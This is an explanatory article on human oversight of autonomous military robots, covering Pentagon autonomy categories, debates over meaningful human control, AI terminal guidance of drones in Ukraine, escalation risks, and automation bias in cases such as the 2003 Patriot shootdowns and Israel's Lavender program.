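# Human oversight of autonomous military robots, and whether human minders remain necessary

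## What a human minder of a military robot does

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use to watch, carry, defend or attack. They include drones, ground vehicles, boats, and guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically. Human oversight means that a person, the robot's minder, approves what it attacks, or watches it and can stop it. This role was clear when every drone needed a pilot to aim it. Software can now find a target, recognise it and steer a weapon into it, so soldiers, lawyers, engineers and philosophers argue over what the minder is for.

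Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain, and they are roughly the same whoever carries it out. First, a person or sensor finds an object of interest. The next step is to identify it, for example as a tank or a tractor, and as the enemy's or one's own. The decision to attack includes a judgement about who else is nearby. After the strike, someone assesses what it hit and whether to strike again.

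According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical strike by either side in Ukraine still involves a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people. A machine can take over any one of these tasks without the others. For example, software that flies the drone for the last few hundred metres replaces the pilot but not the commander.

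### Who picks the target

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09. The Department first issued it in 2012, and in June 2026 the White House ordered another update, so the 2023 wording may not last. The directive sorts weapons into categories by the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to the more familiar phrases about a human in, on or out of the loop.

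| Kind of weapon | Who chooses the target | What the operator can do during the attack | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator | Steer, aim, break off | In the loop |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who selects a single target or a "specific target group" | Depends on the weapon; with a "fire and forget" missile, nothing | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and halt the attack | On the loop |
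| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing | Out of the loop |

Remote control is the only row in the table that the Department does not treat as a level of autonomy. The directive covers remotely piloted armed platforms to the extent that they have autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by laser or wire.

The Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The weapon does not need a person to intervene, but a person may still be able to. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* records that the 2012 text expressly included weapons whose operators can override them, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows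 that the newer text still counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service instead equates the definition with "human out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, a simpler but narrower reading than the directive's. The 2023 revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, noted that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software would not qualify.

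A weapon's category depends on its operator's orders as well as its technical ability. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the company markets it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. The Altius is operator-supervised when used as marketed and semi-autonomous when the operator must approve each target.

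Outsiders can rarely check which orders apply. After a 2021 UN report on the fighting in Libya, some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces on their own, but the manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, which appeared in 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then flies into it. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself.

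### Meaningful human control, and the case for "command"

A person can be in the loop and have little influence on what happens. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a study of road vehicles that also discusses weapons, describes controllers who remain technically in the loop or legally liable but no longer steer the machine effectively, because it is too fast and handles too much information. The phrase "meaningful human control" expresses the demand that control be more than nominal. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*).

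There is still no agreed definition of "meaningful human control". The United States objects that the phrase is subjective and vague, and asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard it can interpret differently for each weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, this standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force will use the weapon, but not manual control of it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the working phrase in the UN talks has become "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

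There is a fair amount of agreement on what human oversight requires, despite the competing phrases for it. Hepworth and colleagues take four requirements from earlier surveys of the literature. First, operators need training and a system that gives them clear and reliable information. Second, they need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they see before they do. Third, the weapon must behave predictably, and testing must establish that it does. Fourth, a framework of accountability must cover the weapon from first design until it leaves service. Only the second requirement concerns the moment of attack.

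*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, moves further away from buttons and reaction times. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's "guidance control". Under this theory, as Liu and Xu summarise it, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons, especially strong ones. For a weapon, one would ask whether the arrangement of people, orders and software would have held fire if a school bus had driven into the target area, and whether anyone can claim that arrangement as their own. An operator who presses "approve" every ten seconds might fail this test, while an unattended weapon might pass if its designers and commanders had built in the right responses, though that condition would be hard to meet.

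The philosopher Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that much of the dispute arises because people want human control for different purposes and do not name them. She distinguishes five purposes. If the purpose is safety and precision, the person belongs wherever tests show that the human and machine work best together, which may be far from the decision to fire. Responsibility allows more freedom, and even an arbitrary assignment can be enough if it is clear. Dignity is stricter, since most accounts of it require a human to take the last step before the killing, so that the death is truly that person's doing. If the purpose is consent or democratic engagement, control belongs partly to the people whom a system affects, which makes sense for parole decisions but hardly applies to an enemy in battle. The fifth purpose is institutional stability, for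 which the mere appearance of control may be enough, as when an army keeps a soldier at a console mainly to reassure the public.

Her paper is a short sketch and does not rank these goals for war. But it explains a common stalemate, in which two people look at the same console and disagree about whether the control is meaningful, one of them thinking about accuracy and the other about dignity.

Hepworth and colleagues would replace the word "control" with "meaningful human command", a term that the researcher S. Kate Devitt introduced in 2023 with a somewhat different meaning. They argue that an army acquires an autonomous system so that nobody has to steer it, and loses that benefit if somebody must supervise it constantly. They would apply to machines the practice of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves the method to a subordinate.

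In a fictional example, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, tells it to put concealment before speed, and asks to be told about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through at first, but the vehicle takes the detour because that fits the commander's purpose. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives partway through.

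Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, which is easy to accept for an ambulance. An armed drone doing the same would lose contact, attack something outside its orders because the attack seemed to serve the commander's purpose, and receive approval afterwards. A commander can call back a vehicle that took the wrong road but cannot undo a strike. The proposal includes tested and certified limits on what the machine may do, but the drone's safety would depend heavily on whether those limits still applied when the radio failed, unlike the 5% limit in the ambulance case.

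### Control before the moment of attack

Both "control" and "command" can include choices that people make hours or years before a strike. Engineers choose the sensors and write the description of a target. Testers look for the conditions in which the weapon fails. A commander sets the area and the length of time in which it may attack, then decides whether to activate it. For a weapon with the human out of the loop, that is the last human decision. The US directive relies heavily on this earlier control. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and it requires weapons to finish their attacks within the intended time and area or, failing that, to break off or request operator input.

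Hepworth and colleagues infer from this chain of decisions that there is always a chain of responsibility too, and therefore no responsibility gap. It is hard to deny that a chain of decisions always exists, but whether anyone in it can fairly be blamed for a particular death is a separate question, which philosophers dispute.

Even careful control before activation cannot account for everything that changes afterward. Suppose a commander checks a stretch of road, finds no civilians, and activates a weapon there for an hour. The check becomes less reliable as the hour passes, because civilians may arrive. Limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter time reduces this risk, but someone or something must still be able to notice if civilians arrive and hold fire.

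### Five weapons

A landmine seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon almost perfectly. Once a soldier has laid and armed it, it can kill without further human action, and it has no minder. One could object that a mine does not "select" anything, since it goes off under whoever treads on it. The directive excludes mines from its scope, which avoids the argument. So a weapon can operate with humans entirely out of the loop and still fall outside the policy on autonomy. The only human decisions about a mine are where and when to lay it.

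A ship's close-in defence gun detects missiles in the last seconds of their approach and shoots at them automatically while a sailor watches. This makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with the human "on the loop". The directive exempts supervised defences of crewed vessels from its special senior review if they fire at objects rather than people and the attack is too fast or too large for a slower response. Davidovic cites anti-missile defences of ships as a case in which human control may not be possible, because the system's whole value is its speed. The sailor can switch the gun off, but for any single missile the decision that matters is the earlier one to put the gun in automatic mode, made with some knowledge of what else is flying nearby.

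Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that has existed since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys them. According to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon from the start. The people who launch it choose a type of target and a search area, but not the particular radar. Because the target class is so narrow, their choice determines far more about what will be attacked than it would for a weapon that hunted "armed men", but it doesn't determine who will be near the radar when the munition arrives.

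A drone that homes in on a target counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, if its pilot chose the target. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link, and their operators gave up control only for the final dive. But once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone back if a child runs up to the target, whereas the sailor can at least stop the "autonomous" gun. The categories depend on who chooses the target, so they are a poor guide to who can still prevent the strike.

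A weapon can also count as semi-autonomous when its operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group a human selected or has begun selecting targets itself.

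A target-recommendation system analyzes images, signals and reports and proposes targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. Because it doesn't fire, it is not usually considered an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that this interpretation overlooks where the important choices are now made, and would extend the definition to any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Even that definition would exclude a system whose every proposal goes to a commander for approval. But if the commander tends to accept the system's proposals and discount evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias, the human's control is only nominal. Experiments and wartime records could show how often this happens.

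The US military approved a targeting doctrine in April 2026 that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

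### The four jobs of a minder

The case for keeping a minder rests mostly on four jobs, one of which is catching errors. In Davidovic's example, software classifies a man carrying a carpet as a combatant with a rocket launcher, and the minder is there to notice the mistake.

Applying the law is a separate task from checking the machine's facts. The man may really have a rocket launcher, as the machine reported, but he may be trying to surrender or standing in a crowded market. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Somebody has to judge whether either rule forbids the attack.

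A minder also answers for the result. If the strike kills the wrong people, a commander or a court can ask the minder to explain it, and can punish the minder if the reasons are bad.

The minder's remaining job is to decide when not to attack a lawful target. The law permits a soldier to attack such a target but does not generally require it, so a minder may let a man go because he is half-dressed and running away, or very young, or because killing him would gain nothing.

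These jobs need not all be done by the same person or at the same time. A test engineer can catch some errors years ahead, and a military lawyer can rule out whole classes of target before a mission. A commander can perhaps answer for an attack she did not watch, if she understood what she was activating. Holding back is the hardest to do in advance, because it depends on what the minder sees of a particular person at the time. A minefield has nobody to do this, and the ship's gun hardly needs anyone to, because it fires at missiles.

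## Why armies want fewer minders: speed, jamming and numbers

A ship's gun that fires at missiles would be useless if a sailor had to approve every shot. Armies that want fewer minders see the same problem spreading to other weapons. They argue that attacks now come faster than people can react, that jamming cuts the link between a robot and its operator, and that robots outnumber trained operators, or soon will. Each claim is true of some missions, but often it justifies only automatic steering or a defence that a person has switched on, not a machine that chooses what to attack.

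### Speed

Missile defence is the clearest case. If an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away, the crew has 80 seconds to detect it, make sure it is not an aircraft, fire, and fire again if the first shot misses. If the missile is three times as fast, they have 27 seconds. Several missiles at once would leave a few seconds for each. This is why at least 30 countries had deployed defences with a human-supervised automatic mode by 2015, including the American Aegis and Patriot systems, according to *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 commentary in Defense One.

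Human minders are not always the weak point in defending against fast attacks, however. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, or roughly 200 a day, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, a news summary of work by the Ukrainian data journalists Texty.org.ua. In the summer it began using more jet-powered drones, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine started shooting down fewer. The journalists blame poor planning, saying Ukraine's leaders had not expected jet drones and had too few interceptors able to catch them. Given that shortage, faster human approvals would not have helped much.

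Speed also matters when a drone chases a vehicle. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), based on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, puts the radio link's delay at two to three seconds. A car at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering at a place the car has already left. Software on the drone does not have this delay, but the pilot can still choose which car to hit before the chase begins.

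Attacks on buildings are rarely too fast for people to control, because a building does not move and the attacker usually picks the hour. An attack on a chosen individual can leave less time, since the person may be in the open for only a minute. But an attacker who hesitates then loses an opportunity, while a ship's crew that hesitates under attack may lose the ship. Armies care about lost opportunities too, and the broader argument for speed is that the side that finds and strikes targets faster, week after week, wins more engagements. This is a real military advantage, but the argument sets no limit on speed, because any pause for thought slows the strikes, including the pause in which a minder notices that the target is a school.

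The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates machines that act first. Some people would instead speed up the human, with brain-computer interfaces or emulated brains that run faster than living ones.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the frequencies that carry the video and commands. The pilot's screen fills with static, the drone stops receiving instructions, and it usually crashes. Small Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Larger ones cover much wider areas. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth also block the signal. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says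 Ukraine's own jamming does too.

Automatic terminal guidance lets a drone fly the last stretch to its target without a link to its operator. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems.

1. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission. Without it the targeting function stays off, which makes a captured drone less useful to the enemy.
2. The pilot flies the drone towards the area by live video. The screen also displays the strength of the signal and how much noise is drowning it.
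3. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a cruise control, which holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side of the jammed zone.
4. Near the target the pilot searches the picture, confirms the target by eye and locks on to it.
5. Software on the drone now takes over the flying and dives at the selected point. It works from the camera's picture and does not need a signal.
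6. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone sideways, for instance towards thinner armour. If the link has gone, the drone carries on alone.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100 and splits the fifth step between programs. One follows the target from frame to frame, one controls the flight, and a neural network redraws the target's outline as it moves.

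The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) followed a drone attack near the Russian border. Jammers had twice stopped ordinary drones from reaching some warehouses where a Russian drone team had apparently moved in. A pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Lipa's navigator checked the camera image against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any soldiers.

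Two people chose that target and had time to check it, but they could not call the drone back. How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies alone. Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could at first lock on to a target from 400 metres away, and from 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 100 km/h, a drone covers those distances in about 14 and 72 seconds. The longer range lets the pilot choose the target further from the jammer, but it also leaves more than a minute in which a civilian could come near the target. In a field test that The New York Times watched, the pilot twice took back control just before the drone hit a moving car, which he could do because nobody was jamming the signal.

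Some drones stay under a pilot's control despite jamming by unreeling a thin fibre-optic cable behind them as they fly. The cable carries the video and commands, and radio noise cannot disturb it. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, while an entire radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. A constant human link is therefore still possible under jamming, but it is expensive for a cheap drone and perhaps impractical at longer ranges.

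### Hit rates, and what the human still decides

The best-known figures are estimates from the same CSIS interviews with people who build and use the weapons, not results of a controlled trial. Autonomous navigation on the final approach raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so attackers need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius, for example anywhere on a tank. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without autonomous navigation, so their hit rate would rise less than threefold, and the increase could be less than one and a half times.

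Despite those percentages, soldiers who use the technology have reservations about it. A captain in a Ukrainian brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts may be right if the software mostly helps average pilots and pilots whose link is about to fail. Terminal guidance also can't help a drone that never gets close to its target. About 10% of the drones in Ukraine's long-range strikes reach their targets, according to a study by the British defence institute RUSI cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

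These drones were rare at first. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of its production, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that its military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. That seems not to have happened. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of the year, equal to about 1% of the 4.5 million FPV drones that, by the Australian Army Research Centre's count, Ukrainian firms made in 2025. That changed in 2026 for longer-range drones. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes drones such as the American-developed Hornet, which fly 30 to 200 kilometres, home in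 semi-autonomously and cost thousands of dollars each. Ukraine uses them in large numbers against supply lines. Analysts assessed that they made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May alone.

In nearly all of these attacks a person still picks the target. Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone strikes on its own once operators have chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The exceptions are recent and mostly Russian, and the V2U is probably one of them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) reports that the V2U drones Ukraine recovered had no parts for communicating with an operator but had enough computing power to recognise targets.

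On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists found no antenna in it, only cameras and a cheap Nvidia computer with stored pictures of the terrain. They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a site, where it picks its target from categories it has learned to recognise, in this case propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there without reaching the tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The CSIS report of April had mentioned civilian casualties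 from the V2U drone, though "casualties" may mean injuries.

This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war, and it depends on whether they interpreted the wreckage correctly. If they are right, the attack does not fit the usual argument from jamming very well. The petrol station was a fixed target that somebody had chosen in advance, so the software did not need to make the final selection within seconds. Leaving out the radio link gave jammers nothing to attack, but it also removed the person who might have seen the building in the way.

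Deep strikes are harder because the operator may lose contact before the target comes into view. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, expects operators to stay involved in the short and medium term. They can guide a drone to the right area, where it searches for the target by itself. But if it flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. A commander who wants such strikes has to accept that danger, limit them to targets the drone is unlikely to mistake, or pay for a communication link that stays connected.

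### Numbers, and how many robots one person can supervise

Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and one FPV strike still takes a crew of three to six. Russia has many more soldiers, so Ukrainian officers want machines to replace people at the front wherever possible. Russia is meeting the same demand for crews by recruiting. Ukrainian intelligence told Forces News (2026) that Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units at the start of 2026 and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year. The United States is also short of recruits. Its forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people, according to Ferguson's essay on uncrewed war, *Ghost in the Machine*.

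Robots can take soldiers out of danger without removing the human minder. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely. Automatic guidance reduces the need for skill as well as for soldiers. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with these functions in half an hour to a day, while manual flying takes long practice. This makes trained operators less scarce, which weakens the argument that there are too few of them to approve each strike.

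Engineers who study how people work with robots have a simple formula for how many machines one person can supervise, a number they call fan-out:

number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

Suppose a robot can run by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of its supervisor's attention. Each robot takes up 20 seconds of every 80-second cycle, so one supervisor can handle at most (60 + 20) / 20 = 4 robots.

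Four is an upper limit, reached only if the robots need attention one at a time and the supervisor switches between them instantly. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to remember what the next robot was doing, each visit lasts 30 seconds and the limit falls to (60 + 30) / 30 = 3. Attacks also tend to bunch together. If four drones find targets at the same moment, the last one waits a minute for its 20 seconds of attention, and at 100 km/h it flies about 1.7 kilometres in that time.

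An army can increase the number of robots each person supervises in two ways. It can build robots that operate alone for longer. If they can run for 180 seconds instead of 60, one person can supervise ten. Or it can shorten the time the supervisor spends on each visit. At five seconds per visit the formula gives 13 robots, but a person can learn little about a target in that time. The formula measures how long the supervisor looks, not how well, so it suits robots that carry supplies better than robots that need permission to kill.

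Swarms need fewer minders per robot, because a person instructs the group and the machines divide up the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this with drones and small ground vehicles at an urban training site, in field exercises that ended in 2021. One person supervised more than 100 robots at once. Researchers estimated the supervisor's workload from body sensors and found that it often rose above the level they counted as overload, though only for minutes at a time, and the supervisor could still complete the missions. But the robots carried no live weapons, and the supervisor gave general instructions, such as to survey a building. The exercises are therefore good evidence that one person can direct a hundred robots, but they provide little evidence about whether one person can judge that many targets.

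Swarms in combat are much smaller. In March 2025 CSIS described Ukraine's as small-scale experiments, and later that year The New York Times reported shared software that passes drones from one pilot to another or arranges them in a tightly timed sequence of attacks. In another Ukrainian experiment, the software times each bomber's attack by its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining munitions, and the group keeps attacking until it detects that the target is destroyed. A person who approves the target at the start has in effect approved every bomb. If the software fails to detect that the target is destroyed, the later bombs may fall on people who have come to help the wounded.

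### Escalation

Fewer minders also means fewer people who can stop a mistake from growing, and critics of automation worry about what happens when both sides have removed them. Defense One's commentary compares this to the stock market on 6 May 2010, when an automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. No single program had to be badly wrong for this to happen. In what the commentary calls a "flash war", one side's autonomous weapons might fire on a misread signal during a crisis, the other side's might fire back, and the exchange might spread before any officer understood how it began.

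The commentary also takes its remedy from the stock market. Regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and the commentary proposes human circuit breakers for weapons. A Patriot battery provides a partial precedent. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots, but its crew, sitting beside it, could switch it off before it did so again. A drone that has flown out of radio range has no crew beside it. A software kill switch needs a working link and a program that still responds to it, and jamming or a malfunction could take away either.

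Ferguson worries more about how people will behave than about reaction times. He expects wars between machines to be easier to start, because leaders will think them cheap, and harder to finish, because the fear and anger that drive wars will remain. This historical argument is difficult to test, and the flash war is so far only an analogy. The war in Ukraine does not settle the question. Both sides have automated parts of their attacks without any known runaway exchange, but they were already fighting a full-scale war, so a misfire could hardly have started one.

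Supporters of automation usually reply that their opponents' automation leaves them no choice. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that his country must field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. CSIS argues in its 2026 paper on defining autonomy that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

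The reply is convincing for defence. If an opponent sends missiles or swarms faster than a crew can approve shots, the crew needs an automatic mode, whatever its view of autonomy in general. The reply is much weaker for attacks on buildings or chosen people. An enemy who bombs petrol stations without a pilot does not make it harder for an army to check its own targets first, although checking may mean losing some strikes. Even CSIS recommends experimenting in training and exercises, which would give American forces experience without sending unsupervised weapons into battle.

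It also leaves the worry about escalation unresolved. If each side automates because the other has, both end up in the fast, unsupervised exchange that the critics describe. Circuit breakers work on a stock market because one authority can stop every trader at once. An army that pauses its weapons cannot be sure the enemy will pause too, so rivals would need to agree on how to halt before a crisis.

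## Whether human minders catch the machine's mistakes

A minder who has a working link and the power to stop an attack still has to notice that something is wrong. Catching errors is the easiest of a minder's four jobs to study, because mistakes leave wreckage and prompt inquiries, and psychologists can reproduce the task in a laboratory. Minders do worst when they have only seconds and see only what the machine shows them.

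### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, leads to two kinds of mistake. A minder may approve a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a missile launcher, or may overlook a real danger because the software gave no warning.

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

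Trusting a machine that is nearly always right saves effort and usually gives the right answer, but it also takes away the reason to look closely. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So a more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but its minder is less likely to catch each one.

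Minders also lose attention, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. If a system is wrong once in a thousand cases, its minder sits through hundreds of correct ones between errors. Minders lose track of the situation too, because information they once handled now goes straight to the machine. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace this concern to studies of cockpit automation in the 1990s. A pilot who has been watching the autopilot may have to work out during an emergency what the aircraft was doing a minute ago, which a pilot flying by hand would already know.

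Lack of time makes all of this worse, because a person with only a few seconds can agree or disagree with a label but can't investigate it.

More time helps minders catch a machine's mistakes only if they have another source of information. If a screen labels an object "enemy missile" and the crew has no camera, no second radar and nobody to call, they can't check whether the label is correct, however long they have.

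### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a crew watches the results as symbols on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. In April, another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot also wrongly tracked a second American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar in response.

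The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of the Patriot's engagements were friendly fire, a rate it called unacceptable. That fits the count of nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, or two of eleven engagements.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with one battery, said the screen showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and at other times labelled American aircraft as missiles (quoted in The Register, 2004). He said operators wondered whether targets were real. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list display problems including clutter, a lack of immediate feedback and false targets. The training simulators did not cover false targets, so crews first encountered them in war.

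The crew had one check that did not depend on the radar's classification. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder, a device that answers a coded radio challenge. The crew got no answer from the Tornado, just as they would have got none from an enemy missile. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command concluded that the Tornado's transponder was faulty and that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules.

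The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed both the system and the way the Army used it. According to SpaceNews, the panel's 2005 report said that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the identification systems, which performed poorly, and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that "the operating protocol was largely automatic" and reports that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and notes that the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

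Central Command's account and the panel's are compatible. The transponder failed, and the crew had no other way to find out what was coming. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant after 2003. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The operators did what their training and orders told them to do, so calling them lazy or gullible would be too simple.

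Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Americans and British controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft was theirs. He said that if the Patriot could not tell a missile from a plane, it needed much more restrictive rules for firing. A commander could have written stricter rules days earlier, when there was time to think, though they might also have let a real missile through. The panel still called the Patriot a "substantial success" because of the Iraqi missiles it had stopped.

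### Lavender, and what a quick review is worth

People who review target lists run short of time because there are many targets and commanders want to attack them quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They estimated that the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

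The army disputed this account. It said that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful.

Outside researchers disagree about the reported 20-second reviews. Kahn and her co-authors write in a footnote that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. That would not make human review more effective, because a commander who decides that a 90% chance of being right is enough has accepted some wrong targets in advance, and a reviewer who applies that standard correctly will approve them.

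Whatever happened in Gaza, simple arithmetic shows how much the quality of a review matters. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers stop some of the wrong ones. For simplicity, assume they never reject a correct one.

| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Wrong targets stopped | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets as a share of approved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
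| None | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |

If a machine proposes 100 attacks on the wrong people or places, reviewers who catch 10% of these errors hardly change the outcome, although the army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike. Reviewers who catch half prevent as many mistaken attacks as halving the software's error rate would, but they still approve the other fifty.

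Real reviewers also reject some correct targets. If the better reviewers rejected a tenth of the 900 correct recommendations, the army would lose 90 lawful targets, and 5.8% of the attacks it carried out would still be wrong. A commander under pressure may notice the lost targets sooner than the wrong attacks.

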